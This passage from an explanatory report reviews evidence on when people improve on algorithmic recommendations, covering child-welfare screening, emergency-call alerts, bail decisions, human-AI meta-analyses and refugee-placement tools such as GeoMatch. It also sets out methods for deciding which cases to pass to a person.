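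A very high or low acceptance rate is no easier to interpret. A dispatcher who accepts 99 per cent of recommendations may be too trusting or may have an excellent algorithm, while one who accepts only half may be too suspicious or may have a poor algorithm.

A better test compares how often people refuse wrong recommendations with how often they refuse right ones. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the person refuses, and f the share of right ones that the person refuses. With two options per case, the person improves on the algorithm only if:

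w × h > (1 − w) × f

If 20 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a person must reject wrong ones at more than four times the rate of right ones to improve on the algorithm. If only 5 per cent are wrong, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. A dispatcher who rejects 5 per cent of the good recommendations would then have to catch 95 per cent of the bad ones to match the algorithm. As algorithms improve, people therefore have to get better at spotting errors for their overrides to remain worthwhile, unless the errors they catch are especially serious.

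### Wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

To test whether people reject the right recommendations, researchers need cases where the algorithm was wrong and its users had not been warned. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such cases.

Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. It shows a score from 1 to 20 for each call. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

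Some of the tool's scores were wrong, partly because database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the tool's launch.

Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after the launch, but they shifted towards calls with high scores. Among calls that the recalculated score put in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

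Staff were also less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all the calls it marked as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low and for 15 per cent of the others.

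Hotline staff therefore avoided many omission errors. They did less well with commission errors, since they still investigated most of the calls the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this. But at lower scores, where staff needed no approval, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

Staff were also well placed to notice this kind of fault. They could hear the call and open the family's records, which still contained the correct entries. It is much easier to see that a score looks too low for a family with a long history than to notice that a model has given the wrong weight to correct data.

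The study has other limits. Most of the errors were small, and they were not randomly assigned. The recalculated score is only a prediction, and it may reflect details that changed after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. The results are still good evidence that experienced staff can catch some serious errors when they have their own source of information and time to use it.

### Alerts during emergency calls

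Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen had much less time. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that listened to emergency calls. Every second, it recalculated the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest, and if that passed a threshold, it could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the researchers randomly selected about half of these alerts to show and suppressed the rest.

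The main comparison covered 654 calls in which the program had correctly detected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, while the program took about 1.4 minutes.

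The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, but a gain that large was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them, which would hide part of the benefit.

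Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite having correct alerts on their screens. Their caution was understandable, because more than four in five alerts were false. The program also gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in the trial, including the suppressed ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many lives the earlier recognition would save and how badly other patients needed those crews.

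The program is old by current standards, and a newer one might raise fewer false alarms. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, reports that emergency services around the world now use AI to assist dispatchers, and estimates that dispatchers using traditional methods miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. A more accurate program could therefore still help a great deal, but the Copenhagen trial shows why a service should measure both how accurate the alerts are and how dispatchers respond to them.

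### Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail decisions give some of the most detailed evidence on who overrides algorithms well. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with a recommendation from an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

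The law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done after release. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the most lenient judges released many defendants whom others would have detained. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from how those defendants behaved to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges would not look less accurate merely because they released more people.

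On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The more accurate judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others, and in similar-looking cases, so a court that tracked only compliance rates could not have told the two groups apart. The main difference seems to have been how they used private information. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

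These results are a strong argument against assuming that overrides contain useful knowledge, although they also show that some judges have such knowledge. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10 per cent reliably, so a court could not let only those judges override the algorithm.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict this. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of these cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but always following it would have led to unnecessary demands for cash bail more often.

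In the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge and the algorithm agreed in just under 76 per cent of cases when the judge saw the recommendation and in 70 per cent when the judge did not. The recommendation thus changed few decisions, although the 76 per cent figure alone might suggest that the judge relied on it heavily.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, while the Wisconsin study used the recommendations unchanged. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in about 37 per cent of the cases where the judge did not see its advice, and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent of them. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still give poor recommendations if somebody sets the threshold too low.

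How bad the Wisconsin algorithm looks also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For new crimes, the data clearly favoured the judge only if one counts an unnecessary demand for cash bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. These results are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method.

If dispatchers mostly override in one direction, such as by ignoring alerts, the dispatch service should first check the alert threshold. Raising it would reduce false alerts, but the system would also miss some real emergencies. If dispatchers override in both directions, changing the threshold is less likely to help.

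Judges may also follow or reject recommendations for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Alex Albright, an economist, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. A dispatcher who fears blame for a late ambulance might likewise follow the software even when they doubt it.

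Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

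### Whether people and algorithms do better together

Studies of hotlines, ambulances and courts might be unusual, so results across many experiments are a useful check. The best outcome is complementarity, in which a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 is a difference as large as the typical spread in performance.

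Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The second result depended strongly on which was better. Combining them led to a gain of 0.46 when people were better alone and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

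| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The first results, from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

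The estimated loss is larger in 2026 than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so human-AI combinations have not necessarily become worse. Only 54 of the experiments in the newer analysis measured the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 when the most unusual ones are excluded. The AI agents that read the papers may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models in them are probably weaker than those available in late 2026.

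If AI keeps improving faster than people do, it will more often be the better of the two, and people will find it harder to add anything by overriding it. But these averages are not enough to tell us whether dispatchers should override recommendations. Someone judging a hotel review has only its text, while a dispatcher may know about a gate that the algorithm doesn't, or be able to phone someone and check. That private information may give the dispatcher a much better basis for refusing a recommendation.

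In a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together and did better than either alone in all four versions of the experiment. The gain was larger when people noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's advice and overrode it for that reason. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal Management Science, reports both results.

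*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they disagree with an AI, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. People changed their minds in only 34 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted their first judgement and was right, and kept their own answer in 80 per cent of cases when it contradicted them and was wrong.

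People therefore refused 80 per cent of the bad advice and 66 per cent of the good advice. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and in about 13 it disagreed and was wrong. People refused the good advice in about 14 of the 21 cases and the bad advice in about 10 of the 13, so more than half of their refusals were mistakes. They would have done better to accept the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it.

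### Why people misjudge recommendations

Checking a recommendation takes time. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on software. But in the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers in a hurry ignored correct alerts, which suggests that pressure does not always have this effect. People who cannot investigate a recommendation may do what they normally do, whether that is accepting the advice or keeping their first judgement.

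Even with enough time, people rarely learn whether an override was right. Suppose a dispatcher replaces the recommended driver with another, who delivers the load on time. The dispatcher may count this as a success, although the recommended driver might also have arrived on time and left a better driver free for the next load. The dispatcher may feel experienced after a hundred such overrides without having any evidence that they helped.

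Judges have the same difficulty, because they never see what the people they detained would have done if released. Yale Scientific reported on a study in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Without feedback on their answers, they did substantially worse than an algorithm and kept overestimating the risk of violent crime. They adjusted their predictions to the lower actual rate when they were given feedback.

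Limited experience can also mislead people. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study on a large ride-hailing platform, found that drivers were less likely to follow advice about where to go for passengers when it conflicted with their own past experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing.

A driver may have visited a particular place at a particular hour only a few times. Suppose a spot produces a passenger within ten minutes on 70 per cent of evenings. About 22 per cent of drivers who have tried it three times will have waited longer than ten minutes at least twice, and would therefore have a bad impression of a good spot. An algorithm with records from thousands of drivers would not have this problem.

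But refusing the advice is not always a mistake. Some drivers may know about a road closure, and a platform may recommend places that help its passengers more than the driver. The study explains why drivers refuse, but it does not show that each refusal cost them money. Following other drivers is a weak reason to refuse, though, since a place full of drivers may have few passengers per driver.

A vivid event can distort judgement, as a few bad visits can. The less accurate bail judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A dispatcher might similarly avoid a good driver for months after one disastrous delivery.

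People may also give the algorithm the same weight in every case, whether or not they have information it lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), whose work the special issue also summarises, call this naive advice weighting. Suppose the software predicts that a trip will take 30 minutes and the dispatcher expects 50. A dispatcher who always splits the difference will plan for 40. That may be ten minutes too short if the dispatcher knows that a bridge is closed, or ten minutes too long if they have only a hunch. They should rely on their own estimate in the first case and on the software in the second.

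Finally, people may lose the skill they need to spot errors. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper on industrial automation. Operators who seldom do a job get out of practice, yet they still have to take over when the machine fails. Berger and colleagues point out the same paradox in AI advice, which leaves people with the final say but may make them worse at using it.

Suppose a dispatcher used to choose 100 matches a shift and now chooses only the five that the software cannot handle. The dispatcher would need 20 shifts to get as much practice as one shift used to provide, and the five remaining cases are probably harder than average. A new dispatcher would have to learn from those cases without first handling many ordinary ones.

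Staff in the hotline study may have been unusually good at catching the tool's errors because they had learned to screen calls before the county introduced it. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. Without a follow-up study of those later hires, we do not know how quickly the skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

### Changes with measured effects

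One simple way to help people judge recommendations is to list the algorithm's inputs. In three experiments on predicting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that such a list helped people decide when their own information justified a different answer. For example, a dispatch screen could show that the estimated arrival time includes traffic but not loading delays. Dispatchers would then know not to add extra time for traffic, but to adjust the estimate when they hear that a warehouse is short of staff.

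Letting people correct the inputs can also work. In a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let staff adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Profits rose by 4.92 per cent on average, according to the special issue. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. This supports the argument for letting dispatchers report a closed road or a broken truck and then rerunning the algorithm, although stocking shelves is slower than dispatch.

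Berger and colleagues evaluated a different arrangement, in which the person decides before seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this arrangement was right 4.45 percentage points more often than showing people the AI's advice. The researchers calculated this by combining decisions people had already made and did not test the arrangement in a working service.

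The method needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and it may not beat the AI alone. In the disagreements, the second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and against it in 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. Applied to the 21 and 13 cases above, these rates give about 21 right decisions, the same as always accepting the AI's answer. The arrangement may suit an organisation that must have a person decide, but the gain over AI advice alone doesn't justify adding people to a process that works well without them.

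Dispatch would also be harder than these yes-or-no questions. Two good dispatchers could choose different drivers from a fleet of 50, so disagreements would be more common and would not always mean someone was wrong. A service might use the method for simpler questions, such as whether a call needs an advanced crew.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the researchers did not design that comparison to establish cause and effect. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted more of the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, but were right no more often.

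Daish and colleagues tested a more specific kind of explanation, a warning about possible ethnic bias in the AI. They asked 48 people without legal training to decide whether to grant parole. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with AI advice and these warnings than when they decided unaided, but the warnings added only a little to the effect of the advice, which the researchers had balanced in advance. The researchers also generated the bias figures in the warnings at random, so the experiment does not show whether people can use an accurate warning to identify a biased recommendation.

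Feedback on people's own performance can make them more willing to use an algorithm. In an online hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), managers who learned how well they had chosen candidates handed the decision to the algorithm 50 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent without this feedback. Such feedback reduces overconfidence, but the result does not show that managers learned which individual recommendations to reject.

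Dispatchers would need feedback on the matches they refused. A service could provide some by carrying out a small random share of the recommendations that dispatchers wanted to override, as Zalando did with prices, and showing them the results. It would have to leave out cases where a dispatcher had reported a danger. The risk would be small for a freight company choosing between two suitable drivers, and after a few hundred cases its dispatchers could begin to see which kinds of override save time.

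## Which decisions to automate and which to pass to a person

Once a service has learned which kinds of case its dispatchers improve, it can use a deferral rule, under which the software decides the cases dispatchers hardly ever improve and passes the rest to them. This can save staff time with little loss in the quality of decisions.

### Where human effort reduces error most

Raghu and colleagues found that estimating both the algorithm's and the person's chance of error on each case works better than passing on the cases the algorithm is least sure of. Their method estimates how likely a person is to be wrong after a given amount of effort, then looks for the division of cases with the fewest expected errors for a fixed total amount of human effort.

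Suppose a person has time for one of these three cases:

| Case | Chance the algorithm is wrong | Chance the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% |

The algorithm's confidence is lowest on case 1, but the person would find that case almost as hard. In 100 such sets of cases, the algorithm alone would make about 47 mistakes. Passing case 1 to the person reduces this to 45, and passing case 2 instead reduces it to 37. A person who decided all three cases would make 39 mistakes, which is worse than passing only case 2 and takes three times the work.

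Raghu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic damage when deciding whether a patient needs to see a specialist. Doctors alone were wrong about roughly 5.5 per cent of the photographs and the algorithm alone about 4 per cent. Dividing the photographs between them was more accurate than full automation, with an error rate of about 3.5 per cent.

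The improvement had two causes. The algorithm's mistakes were concentrated in a small share of the photographs, and on about 5 per cent of them the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. Dividing the work also freed doctors' time. If the algorithm takes half of the photographs, two doctors can look at each of the others for the same total effort.

Some organisations think a machine's mistake is worse than a person's. They could still automate part of this task, because the algorithm made no mistakes on the 44 per cent of photographs that the method ranked as most suitable for it. (That does not prove it never would. Even a run of 1,000 photographs without a mistake is compatible with a long-run rate of three in 1,000.)

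These error rates were measurable because several doctors had discussed each photograph and agreed on an answer. A dispatch service has no such agreed answers, so it would need experiments like Zalando's to estimate its dispatchers' errors.

### Why matches are harder to divide

A match uses up capacity that another case may need, whereas a decision about one photograph has no effect on the next. Suppose town X has one place left for a refugee family and town Y has plenty. The table shows each family's chance of finding work.

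| | Town X | Town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 62% | 55% |
| Family 2 | 60% | 20% |

If family 1 arrives first and goes where its chances are best, it takes the place in X. Family 2 then has to go to Y, and the expected number of families that find work is 0.82. Sending family 1 to Y and family 2 to X raises this number to 1.15.

Ahani and colleagues found the same problem in data from HIAS, an American resettlement agency. A large share of families had their best prospects in the same town, though some gained much more from it than others. The agency's software placed each weekly batch as well as it could, so it filled that town early in the year, partly with families who gained little from it. In simulations, this approach achieved only about 90 per cent of the employment possible with perfect foresight.

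Their improved method puts a price on each place, based on what it is likely to be worth to later arrivals. In the example, the last place in X is worth 40 points to family 2, the difference between 60 and 20 per cent. Family 1 would gain only 7 points from it and so should not take it. With such prices, the software achieved over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect foresight. (Both percentages are based on predicted jobs, and the predictions may be wrong.)

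If the algorithm places its cases first, the person handling the deferred cases can use only the places that are left, and a family the person understands well may have nowhere good to go. The service therefore has to judge a division of cases by the result for all of them together, rather than by adding up separate error rates as Raghu and colleagues could with photographs.

### Learning how many matches to defer

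*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoMatch, a method for judging how to divide matching decisions between an algorithm and a person. For example, a hospital might have n patients to match to appointments and leave b of them to a person.

1. The algorithm estimates each patient's chance of attending in each time slot.
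2. It makes the n − b matches with the highest total chance, within each slot's capacity. A single calculation decides both which patients it keeps and where they go.
3. A person matches the other b patients to the places still free.
4. The system counts how many of the n patients benefited and adds the result to its record for that value of b.
5. It chooses a value of b for the next group of patients and starts again.

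The person sees no recommendation for the deferred patients, so automation bias can't affect those decisions.

To choose b, the system gives each possible value a score:

score(b) = average result with b so far + √(2 × ln T ÷ number of times it has tried b)

T is the total number of rounds. The second term is a bonus for values the system has rarely tried. With 2,000 rounds, the bonus is 1.23 after ten tries and 0.39 after a hundred. The system always uses the value with the highest score, so it keeps returning to rarely tried values until it has enough evidence to drop them.

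Let b be the number of matches left to the person, out of n. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that, with the best b, the average result is at least as good as the person or the algorithm would achieve alone. The options include b = 0, where the algorithm makes every match, and b = n, where the person does, so the best option can't be worse than either.

Even with the guarantee, sharing the work can produce a worse result than the algorithm would alone. Suppose families 1 and 2 are both waiting and b is 1. The algorithm's surest match is family 1 in town X, at 62 per cent, which leaves the person to send family 2 to Y. The result is 0.82, whereas the algorithm would have reached 1.15 by placing both families itself. CoMatch would learn from such results to avoid b = 1, but it would place some families badly while learning.

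The researchers tested the method with 800 people recruited online, who completed 6,400 tasks for a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and 10 time slots with two places each. The algorithm placed 0 to 15 of the patients, and the participant had two minutes to place the rest. The researchers then used these results to simulate how CoMatch would learn.

The best b was 18, so the algorithm placed only two of the 20 patients. Even that small reduction in workload seems to have helped, because participants left more patients unplaced when they had more to deal with. For the strongest 40 per cent of participants, the best b was 20, so the algorithm added nothing. For the middle fifth, the best b was 15, so the algorithm placed five patients.

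The best b for the weakest 40 per cent of participants was 18, which is surprising because weaker participants should benefit from doing less. The researchers had assigned unplaced patients to free slots at random, which made poor performance look better. When they left those patients unplaced, the best b for this group fell to 10.

The main limitation is that the researchers gave participants better information than the algorithm had. For one type of patient and one time slot, the algorithm estimated a 40 per cent chance for everybody. The true chances were mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, and participants could see them as shades of green. An algorithm with the same figures could have found the best plan by itself. The study shows that CoMatch can find a good division when people know more than the algorithm, but it does not show how often real schedulers know more.

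CoMatch also needs results to learn from. A hospital knows within days or weeks whether patients came to their appointments. A resettlement agency that measures employment after three years would have to wait that long for its first result, and conditions might have changed by then.

### Choosing which questions to ask a person

A service can also divide the work within a single case, by asking a person only some of the questions that the decision depends on. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study how to choose those questions. (They call this "dispatching", but they are sending questions to experts rather than vehicles to customers.)

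In their model, an AI system first rates a case on several factors. A person then judges a few of the same factors, and a statistical model combines all these ratings to predict the outcome. In the simplest version, the value of asking the person about factor j is:

value(j) = β(j)² × V(j)

V is how much the person's judgement varies in ways that the AI's ratings do not predict. β is how strongly the unpredicted part of that judgement is related to the outcome.

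Suppose β is 2 and V is 0.01 for one factor, while β is 1 and V is 0.09 for another. The values are 0.04 and 0.09, so the person should judge the second factor. It has a weaker relationship to the outcome, but the AI is much worse at predicting what the person will say about it. Disagreement between the AI and the person is a poor reason on its own to ask the person. If the AI always rates a factor 0.2 too high, the statistical model can subtract 0.2, and asking a person adds nothing.

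Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They had three inexpensive language models rate the papers on ten aspects, to predict the average score out of ten that reviewers had given each paper. With ratings from GPT-5-mini alone, the predictions were wrong by about 0.70 points on average. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced this error to 0.481, and combining the AI's ratings with human judgements on just three aspects reduced it slightly further, to 0.475. With the other two language models, adding human judgements on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 points of that from the full human review.

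The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was and how much it mattered. So a fixed list of those three would have done equally well. Choosing aspects at random was clearly worse, and so was asking about the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree most.

However, a language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, so reviewers made no new judgements. The same reviewers had also given the scores that the method was meant to predict, which probably makes the results look too good. In a stricter test, Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's comments to help predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects still provided between 88.7 and 94.5 per cent of the improvement that all ten provided.

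The rule never selected a question about ethics, because fewer than 4 per cent of reviews discussed it. A freight company that used the same method might stop asking whether a load was hazardous, since the answer is nearly always no. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which questions a person must always answer. For other questions, the method could help a busy dispatcher decide which phone call to make before the software plans the route, although the experiment covered only peer review.

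### Refugee placement in practice

Refugee placement is one of the few kinds of matching where people and algorithms have shared decisions for years and researchers have measured the results. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2018) describes Annie MOORE, a recommender that HIAS began using in May 2018. It maximises the expected number of refugees who find work within 90 days of arrival. It stays within each town's capacity and rules out towns that cannot support a family, for example because nobody there speaks the family's language.

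Staff choose which of these limits to apply, and they can change any match the software recommends. In the later version by Ahani and colleagues, they can also replace the software's forecast of how many refugees will arrive. The software uses this forecast to set the value it assigns to keeping a place open, because there is little reason to save the best places if few families are coming.

In 2017, arrivals were only 65 per cent of the official capacity. HIAS had expected a worse climate for resettlement right after the presidential election in November 2016, and in January it knew of plans to cut admissions, but the official capacities did not change until March. In a simulation of that year, giving the software the revised numbers in March raised employment from 95 to 97 per cent of the best possible. Staff might have raised it further by entering what they knew in January, without overriding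 any matches.

Researchers at Stanford University and ETH Zurich developed a similar tool, GeoMatch. It also predicts employment in each place and recommends matches within capacity limits, but in Switzerland it maximises the share of months that refugees work in their first three years.

Tests on past data suggested that both tools could produce large gains. Trapp and colleagues estimated that Annie MOORE would have raised employment among refugees whom HIAS resettled in 2017 by 22 to 38 per cent, depending on the limits staff applied. Stanford University reported projected gains from GeoMatch of about 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in Switzerland.

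Such projections can show gains that don't exist. Suppose a family has a 40 per cent chance of finding work in every town, but the model's estimates are 10 points too high in half of the towns and 10 points too low in the others. The software will choose a town where the estimate is 50 per cent and show a gain of 10 points, although the choice made no difference. This is known as the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, created artificial refugee data in which no placement method could do better than chance. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of around 60 per cent.

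The GeoMatch team replied with new estimates for the United States in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used methods that draw on the actual results of refugees who happened to go where the software would have sent them. The original projected gain was 13.2 percentage points. The new methods gave between 9.6 and 14.2 points in the most direct re-analysis, so the winner's curse probably does not explain most of the projected gain. But few refugees had gone to the recommended place by chance, and some margins of error included zero.

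### What the Swiss trial found

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). From January 2020 to June 2023, Swiss placement officers received a recommended canton, or region, for each refugee case in the trial. The GeoMatch algorithm chose the canton for a random half of the cases. For the others, the system drew a canton at random within the same quotas, which is close to the usual procedure. Officers did not know which method had produced a recommendation, and they could override any of them.

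In the 2,000 cases analysed, refugees in the comparison group worked in 22.3 per cent of months over the first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 4.33 points. The effect grew over time, and in the 36th month the employment rate for individual refugees was 4.6 points higher with GeoMatch. This was a little under half of the 11-point gain the team had projected from past data.

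The trial tested a slightly different system from the projection, which had assumed looser quotas and placed a whole year's refugees at once. The pandemic may also have reduced the benefit. Nearly all of the benefit came from families placed in 2022 and 2023, while a model trained on the job market before the pandemic did little for those placed in 2020 and 2021. However, the researchers had not specified this comparison in advance, and several of them had built the tool.

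The software is cheap to run, so even a modest gain can justify the cost. The researchers assumed running costs of 50 Swiss francs per adult, including officers' time, and estimated that the government would save about 1,300 francs net per adult.

Officers overrode about 3 per cent of the recommendations, often because of family ties or medical needs. They accepted 96.5 per cent of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3 per cent of the random ones, so their acceptance was not evidence that a canton offered good job prospects. This is understandable, since the Swiss authority normally places refugees without meeting them, and officers had little private information about who would find work where.

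The trial does not show what the officers' veto was worth, because they had it in both groups. To find out, the authority would have to carry out some recommendations that officers wanted to override, which would be hard to justify if a patient needed a particular hospital.

Officers had already dealt with many cases of this kind before the trial's software made a recommendation. They screened out families who had to go to a particular canton, for example to join close relatives. The remaining "free" cases made up only about a third of adult placements in the fast-track procedure that supplied the trial's cases. The officers were using a simple deferral rule based on the type of case, without estimating anyone's error.

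It is only partly clear where these tools are still in use in 2026. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoğlu and colleagues, January 2026), a critical study, describes GeoMatch as a recommender that the Dutch government has implemented. According to AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration*, a Swiss government minister confirmed that the migration authority had been testing the algorithm, but this does not establish that the authority adopted it permanently.

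In the United States, the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service started using GeoMatch in 2023, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' undated page *GeoMatch*. HIAS was still using Annie MOORE in 2021. It is uncertain whether either agency uses its tool now, and American use depends heavily on how many refugees the government admits. According to Stanford HAI, work on GeoMatch with American agencies stopped in 2020, when the pandemic closed borders and admissions fell, and resumed in 2022.

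### Rules, exceptions and advice on timing

A service that cannot estimate errors case by case has simpler ways to divide the work.

| Design | What the person does | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| People set the rules | Chooses goals, limits and quotas in advance | Many similar cases, or too little time to review each one |
| People handle exceptions | Decides cases of certain types, or cases that somebody flags | Exceptions are rare and easy to recognise before the match |
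| The algorithm advises on timing | Makes every match, with suggested dates for the work | People match well but work runs late |

Rules can have a much larger effect than overrides. The Swiss authority required each canton to take a fixed share of each of several nationality groups. GeoMatch therefore could not send more than that share of a group to the cantons where its members usually did best, such as those where people spoke a language they knew. Earlier Swiss research found that placing refugees on the matching side of the French-German language border more than doubled their employment over five years. Officers' overrides affected about 3 per cent of cases, while the quotas restricted the choice in every case.

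The quotas may be worth that loss, because they share responsibility among the cantons. But the people who set a rule should know how much it worsens the results, and they can estimate this by running the algorithm with and without it. The gap between 22 and 38 per cent in the projections for Annie MOORE comes from this kind of comparison. A dispatcher who reviews one match at a time would not see such a loss, because every match on the screen already obeys the rule.

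Rules are less useful for one-off facts, such as a burst water main, so a service may also want people to handle exceptions, but these can be hard to find. An algorithm can pass cases with low confidence scores to a person, but it may give a high score to a match that a locked gate makes impossible, because the gate is not in its data. Deferral based on confidence will therefore miss many of the cases where private information matters most, and drivers, customers and local offices need a way to flag cases themselves.

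Exceptions also need capacity, and if the software places routine cases first, it may fill the only town that has the specialist care a later patient needs. At HIAS, when a family fits only in full towns, an officer can increase a town's capacity or waive one of the requirements. A freight dispatcher cannot add a driver on demand, so a haulier may have to keep one in reserve.

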